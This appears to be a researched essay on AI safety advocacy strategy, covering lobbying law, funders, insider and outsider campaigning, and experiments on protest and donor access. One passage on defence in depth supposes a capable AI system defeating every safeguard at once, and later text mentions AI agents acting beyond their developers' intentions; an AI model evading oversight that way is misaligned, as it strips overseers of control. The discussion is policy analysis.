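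The two studies are compatible if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. Survey respondents knew exactly what the governor had done, but few people hear when a flood wall holds. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than about prevention. If so, politicians have less to fear from spending on prevention than they think, and advocates could help by showing them the polling. But real elections involve many other issues, so the surveys are better evidence that prevention need not lose votes than that it would win them.

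### Why new bodies have few defenders

A new committee also faces opposition from the people whose power it would reduce. A chair who loses jurisdiction over AI bills also loses hearings, staff and the attention of companies and donors, which helps explain why existing committees have resisted proposals for a select committee on AI. The benefits of better oversight are spread across the public, so few people would gain enough to ring their representative about it. The economist Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) how a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large one whose members each have little at stake.

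The imbalance is worse before the new committee exists, because only the existing committees have chairs to defend them. Reformers can soften the opposition by offering seats on the new committee to those chairs, though this also lets its opponents influence what it does.

A small office has the same problem once it is running. Closing an office of 150 analysts in the capital produces a saving that politicians can announce at once, while any bad decisions that follow may come years later and be hard for voters to trace to the closure. Cancelling a weapons programme, by contrast, eliminates jobs in many districts, and those districts' members will fight to keep it. Congress shut the Office of Technology Assessment simply by leaving it out of the budget. An office is harder to close if members of both parties use it often, or if its money comes from outside the yearly budget.

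### From promise to practice

Persuading ministers is usually only the first step in a reform. A *promise* is a public statement that the government will act. A *decision* is a formal act, such as a law, an order or a change to a legislature's rules. A *budget line* is money set aside for the work. A *working practice* is what officials do routinely, even after the people who started it have left.

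| Stage reached | Reform | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Scottish commissioner for future generations | Promised in 2021, still not created in December 2025 |
| Decision | US Office of Technology Assessment | Still exists in law, with no money |
| Budget line | US centre for testing AI models | $10 million for 2026, but no longer publishes its safety reports |
| Working practice | Finland's Government Report on the Future | Produced once in each parliamentary term |

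Reforms can skip a stage, as when a minister sets up a unit without a new law, and they can go backwards. Different people control each stage. A prime minister can make a promise, but a finance ministry may refuse to fund it, and a manager three levels down may give the work to someone who already has a full-time job.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a promise has a 60% chance of becoming a decision, a decision has a 60% chance of getting money, and funded work has a 60% chance of lasting:

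0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

Almost four in five promises are not kept, so a promise is a poor measure of an advocacy group's success. Getting more of them kept requires someone to keep asking officials what happened, often for years. Donors may prefer to fund a new campaign, and groups that depend on one or two people can disappear before the work is finished, as the APPG for Future Generations did in 2024.

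### Who can pay for lobbying

The law makes some kinds of advocacy much easier to fund than others. Most American charities come under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which lets donors deduct their gifts from taxable income. These charities cannot support candidates. They can lobby, but lobbying cannot be a substantial part of what they do. Many choose a clearer test that limits their lobbying to 20% of the first $500,000 they spend in a year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. A charity that spent $1.6 million could therefore use about 14% of it to lobby:

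$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $5,000 = $230,000

Only a quarter of that allowance can be spent on urging the public to contact legislators. But a study can take a position on a bill without counting as lobbying if it presents the evidence fairly and does not ask readers to contact their representatives. Donors who want a tax deduction can therefore pay for unlimited research but only a little lobbying.

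Section 501(c)(4) groups can lobby without limit, but, according to a reader's correction on Transformer, donors cannot deduct gifts to them. Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, face a penalty tax if they lobby or earmark a grant for lobbying, though they can give general support to a charity that lobbies within its limit. Donor-advised funds, accounts whose owners have already taken the tax deduction, generally have to support charitable work too. Heavy lobbying therefore depends mainly on companies, unions, individuals who will give without a deduction, and large donors who have set up a separate fund for it.

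British charities have no percentage limit on campaigning. In England and Wales they can campaign to change the law if this serves their charitable purpose, but they cannot exist for a political purpose or support a party. A group that is not a charity can campaign more freely, but donations to it do not qualify for Gift Aid, a tax relief that adds 25p to each £1 given. Any group that spends more than £10,000 in the year before a general election on campaigning that could influence votes has to register with the Electoral Commission.

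### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy was a 501(c)(4) group founded in 2023 to ask Congress for binding laws on AI safety. Its model bill would have required private audits of the most advanced models. A small government office would have checked the audits and could have blocked a model's release if they were inadequate.

According to its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, the centre raised money easily in 2024. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call, and his main difficulty was finding people to hire. In 2025 the centre's funding fell by more than half. By May it had ten staff, about $150,000 in the bank and costs of $133,000 a month. Green-Lowe had applied unsuccessfully to eight funders, including Open Philanthropy, the largest in the field. None gave him specific criticisms. Some preferred other projects or had stopped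 believing in politics as a way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that the centre was a poor choice. He appealed to the public for donations, but the centre closed that year.

Green-Lowe published seven posts about what he thought had gone wrong, which he summarised in *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025). He estimated that three people were researching AI governance for every one advocating it. He thought this was because researchers staffed the main funders and judged applications too informally. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, the fourth post, argues that the main problem in AI policy is companies' incentive to release models too early. He wrote that researchers already understand this incentive and that changing it mostly takes political effort.

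The ratio alone doesn't show that donors made a mistake. Green-Lowe reasoned that the more central activity should have more people, but a lawyer may spend far longer preparing a case than arguing it. He had better evidence when he wrote that the Center for AI Policy was the only organisation listed as endorsing a 2024 bill on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening could help stop terrorists from obtaining the ingredients of a biological weapon. If groups worried about engineered pandemics could not spare anyone to sign a statement of support, they probably had too few advocates.

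He also made an economic case for his bill, which he thought would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. He valued each life at $1 million, so that a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths was worth $1 trillion. This may justify passing such a law, but it is not much help to a donor. If success is worth $1 trillion, the centre's minimum budget of $1.6 million a year would pay for itself with a tiny chance of making the difference:

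$1.6 million ÷ $1 trillion ≈ 1 in 625,000

Nobody could tell whether a lobbying group had a one in 625,000 chance of success or no chance at all, and the same calculation would justify funding almost any of its competitors.

Donors had other reasons to be careful. Unsuccessful advocacy can turn an issue partisan or help pass a bad law, whereas research that fails usually just wastes money. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Stop donating to AI safety research* pointed out that donors also struggle to tell who lobbies well, because lobbying is opaque. For example, the Center for AI Policy reported 406 meetings with congressional offices and changes to three draft bills, none of which passed. It would not name the offices that accepted its changes, because that would have broken their trust.

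Donors had not abandoned advocacy either. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* reports that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had made large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, including for its 501(c)(4) work. These grants weaken Green-Lowe's general charge. The biggest funder may simply have preferred a different advocate.

Readers of Green-Lowe's posts disagreed about what the refusals meant. One warned that when every major funder has passed on a group, there is often a good reason that the funders won't state publicly. Another had worked with the centre and praised its contacts in Washington, and one donor gave $10,000. A commenter on the fourth post said advocacy could backfire, as when safety advocates worked with the Biden administration and Republicans, who had been fairly neutral on the subject, turned against it once the administration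 adopted some of the advocates' ideas. Green-Lowe replied that this was a reason to insist on sponsors from both parties, and that Republican staff he met in 2025 were still open to reducing catastrophic risks.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the funders were right about this group, because the funders kept their reasons private. The congressional staff who meet with lobbyists are best placed to judge them. A funder could interview a dozen staffers in confidence for much less than a year's grant.

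### New wealth from AI companies

A year later, Anton Leicht warned about too much money in *The Flood* (2026). He argues that many employees of AI companies care deeply about safety and will become rich when their companies go public. Some will want to spend the money on politics. Few groups in Washington have the reputation and senior staff to use it well, so most of it could go to a handful of organisations with similar strategies.

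Leicht thinks this would make the money easy to oppose. If AI safety is identified with a few closely linked groups, opponents can raise funds and advertise against them, often for much less than the groups are spending. More money then provokes more opposition. Politicians may avoid the subject altogether, and he says this has already begun after heavy spending by both sides in the 2026 primaries.

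Leicht also worries about what politicians learn from a narrow field. In 2026 Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published the draft Great American AI Act, which would have set federal safety rules for advanced models and overridden many state laws on AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements attacking Trahan over the loss of state laws, without mentioning the safety measures. Leicht thinks the group was entitled to its choice, but a legislator willing to trade something for safety could have concluded that new ideas would bring only attacks.

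The argument for keeping the money together is that a single well-funded coalition can choose one strategy and win with it. Labour unions and child safety groups have far more supporters than AI safety does, and they might leave a coalition that traded away state laws. Leicht answers that spending has diminishing returns. Once a politician has a good message and enough support to stick with it, more money mostly goes to expensive elections whose outcome it may not change. He would rather help politicians in many camps find their own reasons to care about safety.

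Leicht's evidence is thin, since it comes mainly from one primary and one bill, and he admits he liked the bill. More groups would also compete for the same few experienced staff, and legislators could use the groups' disagreements as an excuse to do nothing. There is also a democratic objection, because Leicht wants political groups to reflect donors' views more closely, and donors who still own shares in an AI company might gain or lose from the rules they pay to promote. He concedes that his proposal looks elitist but says the money will come anyway, which is probably true but doesn't make the donors' influence fairer.

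His practical advice is for donors to say now what they would support, so that existing funders can start new groups, test messages and hire experienced people before the money arrives. It takes years to build a reputation in Washington. The Center for AI Policy had spent two years getting to know congressional staff when it closed for lack of $1.6 million a year. A donor who became rich in 2027 could not quickly rebuild those relationships.

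### Serving a government's existing aims

Advocates can also change what they ask for. Jess Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, suggests looking for measures that reduce the risks of AI and also genuinely serve something else that ministers want. A government that wants economic growth might pay for AI tools that speed up vaccine development, which would also help against an engineered pathogen. An institute that tests models can tell ministers where the technology is heading, which is useful whether they are interested in safety or in investment. Preparing for AI-assisted attacks on power stations and hospitals is useful even to a minister who dismisses warnings of human extinction.

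This approach can survive a change of minister. The UK's AI Safety Institute kept testing models for dangerous abilities after the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The approach works best for measures that give a government information or staff. It is much less useful for restrictions, because a ministry whose main aim is growth has little reason of its own to delay a profitable model by six months.

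When a safety policy is justified by another aim, that aim can also displace safety. If a government funds an institute for national security, the institute may concentrate on foreign attackers and neglect other dangers. Whittlestone warns against presenting safety policies under false pretences. A fair check is whether the department would still want the measure if nobody mentioned catastrophic risk. If not, officials will probably drop the safety work as soon as it conflicts with the aim they thought they were funding.

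### Preparing for the moment after an incident

Whittlestone also recommends drafting rules that have no chance of passing today, so they are ready when an incident makes politicians want them. This was the Center for AI Policy's main strategy. Green-Lowe thought advocates had missed such a moment in spring 2023, when warnings from prominent researchers and executives alarmed Congress but nobody had a detailed bill or the contacts to promote one.

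American drug law shows how a disaster can get a stalled reform passed. Congress had been considering drafts of a stronger law since 1933. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Congress passed the law the next year and added a requirement that companies show a new drug is safe before selling it. The Food and Drug Administration still enforces that law. Without the earlier drafts, Congress might have taken longer or passed something weaker.

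Other crises have led to much less lasting change. The White House set up a unit for global health security after the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, but the next administration merged it into another office in 2018, less than two years before Covid-19 appeared. Examples like these cannot show how often a crisis produces a lasting institution, because people remember the institutions that survived more readily than the crises that changed nothing.

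Healy and Malhotra's data are more systematic, though they cover spending, not institutions. Relief spending rose in counties that had suffered more damage, but preparedness spending did not rise significantly. Emergency officials told them that the federal government had concentrated on relief partly because critics of its response to a California earthquake in 1989 and a Florida hurricane in 1992 had complained mainly about slow help for victims. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, grants to fire services, mostly intended to prepare for terrorism, rose sharply. Other spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.59 a person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. Governments seem to respond to complaints made after a disaster, which are seldom about a failure to prepare ten years earlier.

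A crisis can also stop an unrelated reform. Green-Lowe notes that Congress was seriously considering a patients' bill of rights in summer 2001 and dropped it after the September 11 attacks. A war or financial crash could likewise stop an AI bill that was close to passing.

Drafting a bill in advance is still worthwhile, because it costs little and politicians in a hurry tend to use what is already written. But the draft has to suit the incident. A bill about biological weapons would be of limited use after an AI agent shut down a hospital, so advocates need several drafts and someone to keep them up to date. The Center for AI Policy's bill addressed part of this problem with an office to revise its technical thresholds as AI changed.

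The draft should also secure funding for the years after public interest has faded. Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in 1933, after thousands of banks had failed, and funded it through insurance premiums paid by banks, so it has never needed a yearly vote on its budget. An AI safety office could charge developers a similar fee, but its supporters would have to get the fee into law while companies were too embarrassed to fight it.

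## Cooperative and adversarial advocacy: how each is meant to work

Advocates with a draft bill and some money still have to decide how to treat the officials and companies they want to change. *Cooperative advocacy* means helping them and keeping their trust. *Adversarial advocacy* means using public criticism, protest, litigation or elections to make them worse off if they refuse.

Insider advocates work through their access to an institution, while outsiders work through the public. Either can be cooperative or adversarial.

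### Four combinations

As a cooperative insider, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) helped to write a UNESCO report on "red lines", limits that nobody should cross with AI. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Charbel-Raphael (2026) describes how CeSIA, his organisation, noticed that the draft covered what people do with AI but not how AI systems themselves behave. CeSIA drafted the missing section and got it into the report.

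Members of the House of Lords have acted as adversarial insiders. In January 2026 they repeatedly asked ministers what the government planned to do about superintelligence and whether it would consider a ban, according to García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She leads the parliamentary work of ControlAI, a campaign group that had briefed many of those involved in the issue. The peers spoke in public, but their seats in Parliament let them make ministers answer. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that by July one of the peers, the former Labour MP Luciana Berger, was leading ControlAI's push for politicians to recognise AI as a security threat.

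CeSIA has also worked as a cooperative outsider. When the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was in Paris, CeSIA introduced him to Hugo Travers, a French news YouTuber with a young audience, and helped prepare an interview. This took less than a day, and the video has had more than 600,000 views. The interview didn't threaten anyone, and it helped officials only indirectly, by informing voters.

Michael Trazzi acted as an adversarial outsider in 2025, when he spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company, and that protesters have to apply pressure by coming back every day and "actually being annoying".

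### How a cooperative insider works

Charbel-Raphael moved from technical research to policy about two years before he wrote his essay. He admits that he began with what he calls the bazooka, which means arriving at a meeting with urgent talking points and delivering them whatever the official needs. He now recommends a slower method:

1. Listen, and find out what the official is working on that month.
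2. Help with it, perhaps by writing a short note or introducing a useful contact, even if the subject is not your main concern.
3. Keep helping until the official begins to ask for your advice.
4. Raise your main concern once the official trusts you.

Much of this help reduces political risk. Advocates might tell an official in a memo that a measure is safe to support because another government document already uses the same wording. CeSIA can also show a nervous adviser a poll in which French supporters of AI red lines outnumbered opponents by nine to one.

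A helpful adviser can also add new ideas. Under the G7's Hiroshima process reporting framework, AI companies publicly answer a list of questions about safety. CeSIA worked on the list and made sure it included questions on whistleblower protection and on when a severe risk becomes unreasonable. Few people hear about work like this. Charbel-Raphael says that 70% of CeSIA's work consists of private memos and letters, each meant for a single policymaker.

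He prefers to work with the executive in France because the EU's AI Act has already settled much of what a national parliament might have decided. The President's office sets the long-term direction. The Prime Minister's office and a few ministries decide what the French AI safety institute does and which changes to EU law France supports. Military AI and models that companies use only internally fall outside the Act, so he thinks only executive decisions can deal with them. He argues that it is easier to talk to the two or three people who matter than to persuade a whole parliament.

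He thinks it makes more sense in Britain to start with legislators. Prime ministers come from Parliament, and backbench MPs can sometimes force a government to act. An MP a campaigner briefs today might also be a minister in five years.

This contrast is useful but slightly oversimplified. The French parliament can matter a great deal, as it did when it brought down two prime ministers between December 2024 and September 2025. British governments can also resist MPs for a long time, as they did when the Liaison Committee asked for a Committee for the Future. Charbel-Raphael is not completely sure of his choice. If CeSIA had three times its staff, he would put a third of them, as many people as it has now, on parliamentary work.

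### The open campaign

ControlAI takes almost the opposite approach. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* has two steps. Campaigners design policies to stop the development of superintelligence, then tell everyone involved in democratic decisions about the danger and ask them to take a position. Those people include legislators, ministers, civil servants and journalists. The policies would:

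- ban the deliberate development of superintelligence
- prohibit dangerous abilities that could lead to it, such as automated AI research and hacking
- make companies show that an AI system will not use forbidden abilities before they run it
- require a licence to develop advanced AI

Individual countries would pass these laws first and then build support for a treaty.

ControlAI gives its reasons in *Designing the DIP*. It wants a plan that would solve the whole problem if it worked. Testing models for dangerous abilities does not meet this standard, because a company could ignore the results. ControlAI also objects to plans that depend on placing trusted people in influential jobs. There are few such jobs, so allied groups compete for them, and the public has no say. A public campaign can use any number of volunteers, and people in other countries can copy it.

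Gabriel Alfour, who came up with ControlAI's plan, argues in *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026) that most politicians have never heard of the danger. He thinks the hard part is getting their attention and informing them, since people hardly need persuading to care about extinction. A reader replied that information might be enough to get a signature on a vague statement, but that legislators would have to accept the underlying argument to pass a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. That seems right, and the plan ultimately depends on such laws.

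Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, made a related case in 2023 for taking the issue to the public. She wants a worldwide pause on the most advanced models until developers can show that these models are safe. She argues that critics now have to prove AI is dangerous, and that a popular campaign could shift the burden of proof onto companies and give politicians voters' support when they face industry lobbyists.

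Public pressure could also help insiders. Researchers who test AI models often depend on companies for access, but if a company has a bad reputation, it might need the testers' approval more than the testers need its cooperation. Elmore found a similar division of work in animal welfare, where one charity praised the meat producer Tyson Foods for investing in an alternative to conventional meat while another campaigned against the company. Radical groups can also make moderate demands look more reasonable.

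She thinks campaigners should say clearly what a law must achieve and let others work out the details. "Pause AI" is harder to misinterpret than "regulate AI", which could mean almost anything. Some protests have made more complicated demands. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes protesters asking chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else does too, and questions whether such conditional demands can attract many people.

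### ControlAI's briefings as insider work

ControlAI campaigns less as an outsider than its plan suggests. It had no contacts in Parliament when the campaign started in 2024, so García Martínez sent unsolicited emails and kept following up. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and the rest to their staff. Supporters introduced her to their colleagues, and she held further meetings to advise on particular initiatives. She has also briefed the Prime Minister's office.

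Much of the advice in García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* would suit Charbel-Raphael's cooperative insider. She recommends asking parliamentarians about their own concerns and letting them talk. At one meeting already running late, an MP offered to fetch coffee, and García Martínez's colleague accepted despite a long queue. He explained afterwards that people who rush through their talking points look as if they want to make a sale and leave.

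The main difference is that ControlAI soon asks for a public commitment. Its statement for parliamentarians refers to the risk of extinction from AI and says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. But it asks only that the UK government keep its promise to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems, and does not ask for a ban. García Martínez writes that conversations turned more directly to prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the issue. So ControlAI is open about the danger from the start but asks more of legislators over time.

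### Ngo's warning about power

Richard Ngo (2024), who worked at OpenAI at the time, argues in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that AI safety groups provoke some of the opposition they meet. He calls their community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its own power. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, favours people who share its worries and tries to keep some research secret. Ngo argues that outsiders cannot easily distinguish a group that wants power to prevent a disaster from one that just wants power, though he doesn't accuse anyone of selfishness.

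People therefore judge a proposal partly by who would gain from it, and resist it even when the arguments for it are good. Ngo's examples include criticism of billionaire donors, hostile journalism and the growth of a movement for open-source AI. Politico's 2023 reporting on congressional fellows funded by Open Philanthropy also fits his argument. He expects the struggles to get harder as AI becomes more important, because people who are very good at winning power will join in.

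Ngo suggests informing the public and preventing anyone from gaining too much control over AI, because people are less likely to see these efforts as a bid for power. He would also worry less about whether decision-makers already fear AI and more about whether they are competent. He argues that advocates should stop seeing it as their job to ensure a good outcome, because that belief tempts them to control anyone who might spoil their plan.

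Ngo calls his strategy cooperative, but it does not clearly favour insiders. A private adviser backed by a wealthy donor may look more suspicious than a public campaigner. ControlAI and Ngo make similar complaints about placing trusted people in government. A ban on superintelligence would also require a lot of power, but governments that voters can remove would hold it.

The most practical objection to avoiding power is that it leaves more power to companies. Elmore warned that if safety advocates kept quiet, the public would hear mainly from the AI industry. *Pragmatisation the way forward*, a response to a different post by Ngo, recommends working with money and power instead of hoping that better community norms will solve the problem. Ngo partly agrees, writing that nobody can get anything done without seeking some power.

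Another reader of Ngo's 2024 post thinks that more modest behaviour would not have prevented much of the opposition. The reader argues that almost any issue that becomes prominent in the United States will divide the parties unless the country changes its electoral system. Advocates would then have to choose between keeping AI obscure and making it partisan. American politics in late 2026 only partly supports this argument. President Trump opposes mandatory rules, but Republicans helped to found the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

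Ngo's advice can also be hard to apply. When he returned to the subject in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, 2025), a reader replied that telling people to be virtuous is not enough to guide their decisions. For example, Ngo gives advocates reasons to be careful, but no way to decide when a donation is too large to accept.

### Small measures

Charbel-Raphael suspects that insiders and outsiders disagree partly about whether small safeguards add up. Insiders tend to believe in *defence in depth*, which means combining imperfect measures such as tests, audits, reporting duties and liability so that harm occurs only if all of them fail.

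Suppose, as an invented example, that there are four safeguards and each misses 30% of dangerous AI systems. If they fail independently of one another, very few systems will get past all four:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or about 0.8%

Now suppose that one dangerous system in ten is capable enough to defeat every safeguard in the same way. Each safeguard can still miss 30% overall if it misses two-ninths of the other systems, but the combined result is much worse:

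0.1 + 0.9 × (2/9)⁴ ≈ 0.102, or about 10.2%

More than twelve times as many dangerous systems now get through. A fifth safeguard of the same kind would hardly help, because it could not stop the most capable tenth of these systems.

Charbel-Raphael accepts that a system able to plan far ahead and recognise its situation might defeat all the technical safeguards at once. He thinks legal measures are more likely to fail for separate reasons. For instance, politicians might weaken an audit rule while courts still enforced liability. A safeguard might also detect a system misbehaving, and that evidence could persuade governments to do more.

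ControlAI doubts that evidence will lead to action. The events of 2026 partly support both views. Australia's government promised a regulator after the Medicare breach led it to act, but has not yet passed a law. The US government's testing centre stopped publishing its safety reports.

Campaigners also use small steps. Alfour wants a series of public political actions, each harder and more important than the last. His early steps are mostly signatures and speeches, which are worth little unless a law follows. A duty to report AI incidents would be useful even if governments never agreed to anything stronger. Charbel-Raphael's complaint that campaigners sometimes neglect such modest demands is one of his better points. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it would support mandatory disclosure, so a reporting law may now be achievable.

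### Flattery

An adviser who needs an official's trust has a reason to avoid unwelcome subjects. One reader of Charbel-Raphael's essay, who works in the same French field, argued that trusted advisers learn not to disturb officials with anything new and can end up slowing change. Charbel-Raphael agrees that advisers must eventually say what they believe or risk becoming sycophants. But his method includes no rule for when to do so, which means an adviser can always find a reason to wait for the next meeting.

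He measures CeSIA's success partly by how often official documents cite its recommendations. Alfour objects that officials mostly cite ideas they already find acceptable, so a high count may only show that the adviser has adapted to the officials. The UNESCO section is a reasonable answer, since the draft had almost nothing on loss of control before CeSIA intervened. But the answer is weaker because the report doesn't bind any government or company.

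Campaigners also want people to like them, and they could soften their message to win another signature. ControlAI guards against this by showing every parliamentarian the same statement. Before the first meeting, a private adviser could similarly write down what to tell the official and by when, and give a copy to a colleague.

### Mistakes that nobody sees

The same reader raised the harder problem that nobody outside can criticise bad advice given in private, and the adviser's reputation may not suffer. If only three or four officials matter, one clumsy organisation could also make them less willing to listen to the others, which might never learn why.

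Public campaigns get more criticism. After Alfour published his essay, one reader checked what five of the MPs who signed ControlAI's statement were saying about AI. Another reader called an earlier ControlAI campaign against deepfakes misleading. Alfour disputed this and said he did not much care about the objection unless the critic made a proper case. Critics can therefore point out a possible mistake without changing the campaigner's mind.

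Advisers who work in private do get some correction, because officials can stop answering their emails. But an adviser may not know whether an official who stops replying has lost interest or is just busy. Asking several officials in confidence what they thought of the advice would help, as would publishing old memos once they are no longer sensitive. Neither would fully replace outside criticism, and the lack of it is probably the strongest objection to working entirely in private.

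### Blunt messages

Parliamentary staff and MPs told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and by February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had supported the statement. The warning was wrong about legislators, but it could still be right about a minister's adviser. A campaigner who offends one MP has hundreds more to try, whereas the few people who run AI policy in a ministry all talk to one another, so offending one could alienate the rest.

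ControlAI delivers its blunt message fairly tactfully. García Martínez begins by showing parliamentarians a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and letting them read the names of the scientists and chief executives who signed it, rather than claiming on her own authority that AI could kill everyone. She then explains why the signatories are worried. A parliamentarian who remains doubtful is therefore disagreeing with those experts rather than with her.

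CeSIA's founder also suggests a way to deliver a frank message without risking his own relationships, which is to invite officials to an event where somebody else delivers it. He says that at side events of international AI summits, policymakers had to sit and listen to a researcher who thinks disaster is almost certain, and that some left shaken.

The bazooka approach fails mainly because the visitor doesn't listen, and an advocate can listen and still be honest about extinction. A demand the official cannot meet is more likely to damage the relationship than such honesty. A junior adviser may be willing to hear about the danger but unable to do anything about a worldwide ban. One parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through her explanation to ask what he or she could do, and she now brings up practical steps earlier.

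### Elections

Private access to an executive can disappear suddenly, and Charbel-Raphael calls it a single point of failure. His own organisation, CeSIA, will soon face this problem. France elects a new president in spring 2027, Emmanuel Macron cannot stand again, and the staff who trust CeSIA may leave with him.

Advisers' achievements sometimes outlast their access. The UK's AI Security Institute, which began under Rishi Sunak, has outlasted both him and Keir Starmer. But when Trump returned to office, he revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which included transparency rules. An adviser who expects to lose access should therefore try to get ideas into laws and institutions, and get to know career officials and opposition parties before the election.

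Legislators can lose their seats too, but about 49 of García Martínez's 140 introductory briefings (35%) were with members of the House of Lords, who do not stand for election. They can keep raising the subject after a change of government, though the Lords can usually only delay a bill that the Commons wants. Public opinion may last longer than either kind of access, if people still care about AI when they vote.

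### Concessions on both sides

Charbel-Raphael does not want less outsider work. He partly accepts a colleague's argument that press coverage in English-speaking countries created many of the opportunities that insiders used. He also withdrew a claim, made in an early draft of his essay, that the general public has no power. He points out that in several countries child safety dominates the debate on AI mainly because the public cares about it. He concedes that much of CeSIA's strategy will have to wait if the United States refuses to cooperate until the end of 2028.

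He thought that alarming events had done more than any open letter to make policymakers take AI seriously. In July 2026, however, he still saw little understanding of loss of control. That was before the public learned of the breaches at Hugging Face and Medicare. Campaigners may now need to spend less time explaining that an AI agent can do things its developer did not intend, and more time saying what governments should do about it.

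Elmore presents public advocacy as an addition to insider work. She admits that it could make AI a partisan issue, though she expects this to happen anyway. She also recognises that a pause could be dangerous, because if researchers kept improving their methods while a law limited computing power, the first large model after the pause could be unexpectedly capable. She thinks the extra time for safety research would still justify that risk.

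García Martínez credits some of ControlAI's progress to outside events, including the spread of sexualised deepfakes. She says research is a necessary first step for advocates. She would compromise on the details of a law to protect its main purpose. Alfour accepts that practical compromises might make sense once all politicians have heard about the risk of extinction.

García Martínez held 140 introductory briefings over roughly 18 months, about 59 of them with MPs or their staff. At that rate, she would need more than 16 years to reach all 650 MPs. More staff would speed this up, and MPs also learn from colleagues and the news. Even so, a campaign that waited to reach every MP before accepting a compromise could miss several chances to pass a useful law.

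## Evidence on which kind of advocacy works

Most advocates who argue over whether to help officials or pressure them rely on their own experience. Researchers have tested parts of the question in experiments that randomly assign which protest group people read about or which email a politician's office receives. Because the assignment is random, later differences in responses are probably due to the material people or offices received. None of these experiments followed a campaign through to a law, so the evidence on laws comes from individual cases, which are much harder to interpret.

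### Radical groups and their moderate allies

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested whether a radical group helps or harms a moderate one in the same movement. They ran two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 people in total. Participants read about two organisations. The first had either moderate or radical demands, and used either peaceful or extreme tactics. The second was always the same moderate group.

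The extreme animal rights activists blocked traffic and threw blood and entrails over meat trucks. The extreme climate activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

| Average rating | First group peaceful | First group extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support for the moderate group | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Animal rights: support for the first group | 3.94 | 2.99 |
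| Climate: support for the moderate group | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Climate: willingness to act for the moderate group | 48.9 | 53.1 |

The two experiments used different scales, but dividing each gain in support by the usual spread of the answers (the standard deviation) makes them comparable:

animal rights: 0.24 ÷ 1.70 ≈ 0.14

climate: 3.84 ÷ 27.8 ≈ 0.14

The effect is real but small. If you picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had read about extreme tactics would support the moderate group more strongly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if tactics made no difference. The extreme animal rights group lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained.

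Radical demands did not have the same effect. Demanding an end to all fossil fuels within a year, rather than a phase-out over 15 years, did not significantly change support for the moderate climate group. This matters for AI because most campaigners who want to ban or pause advanced AI combine radical demands with lawful tactics. PauseAI, for example, forbids its members to do anything illegal, according to Transformer. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that calling for a ban will, by itself, make a reporting law look moderate.

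Simpson and colleagues note that their design favoured a positive result, because people read about the two groups one after the other and could easily contrast them. In real politics, opponents try to make the public see the two as one movement. The experiments also measured support for an organisation, which is different from support for its policies. Extreme tactics did not reduce people's support for climate policies, but there was no sign that they won new support either.

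Willer and Feinberg had also worked on six earlier experiments, in which extreme protest made people identify less with the cause, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Both sets of results can be right, since a protest may make its own organisers unpopular while making a calmer group look better.

Something like this may have happened in Britain, where Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the protests, but Social Change Lab, a research group, told Transformer that the protests had greatly raised the issue's profile and that moderate groups then won policy changes. This is one favourable case, and a sharp rise in energy prices at about that time may also have contributed to those changes. Radical activists can also create problems for other campaigners. In 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat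 by an activist linked to the group Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence, but campaigners who had done nothing wrong still had to answer questions about the incident.

### Donors and access

In 2013 CREDO Action, an American liberal campaign group, asked 191 members of the House of Representatives to meet local supporters of a bill to ban a chemical. All the supporters had donated to political campaigns. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, randomly chose which offices to tell this. Emails to 64 offices described the visitors as "local campaign donors", and emails to the other 127 described them as "local constituents".

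| Most senior person at the meeting | Constituents | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were not much more likely to get a meeting, but they met more important people. The numbers are small (12.5% is eight of 64 offices, and 2.4% is three of 127), but the difference is still unlikely to be due to chance. The emails did not describe the visitors as donors to that particular member, so a large donor whom the member knows personally may get even better access.

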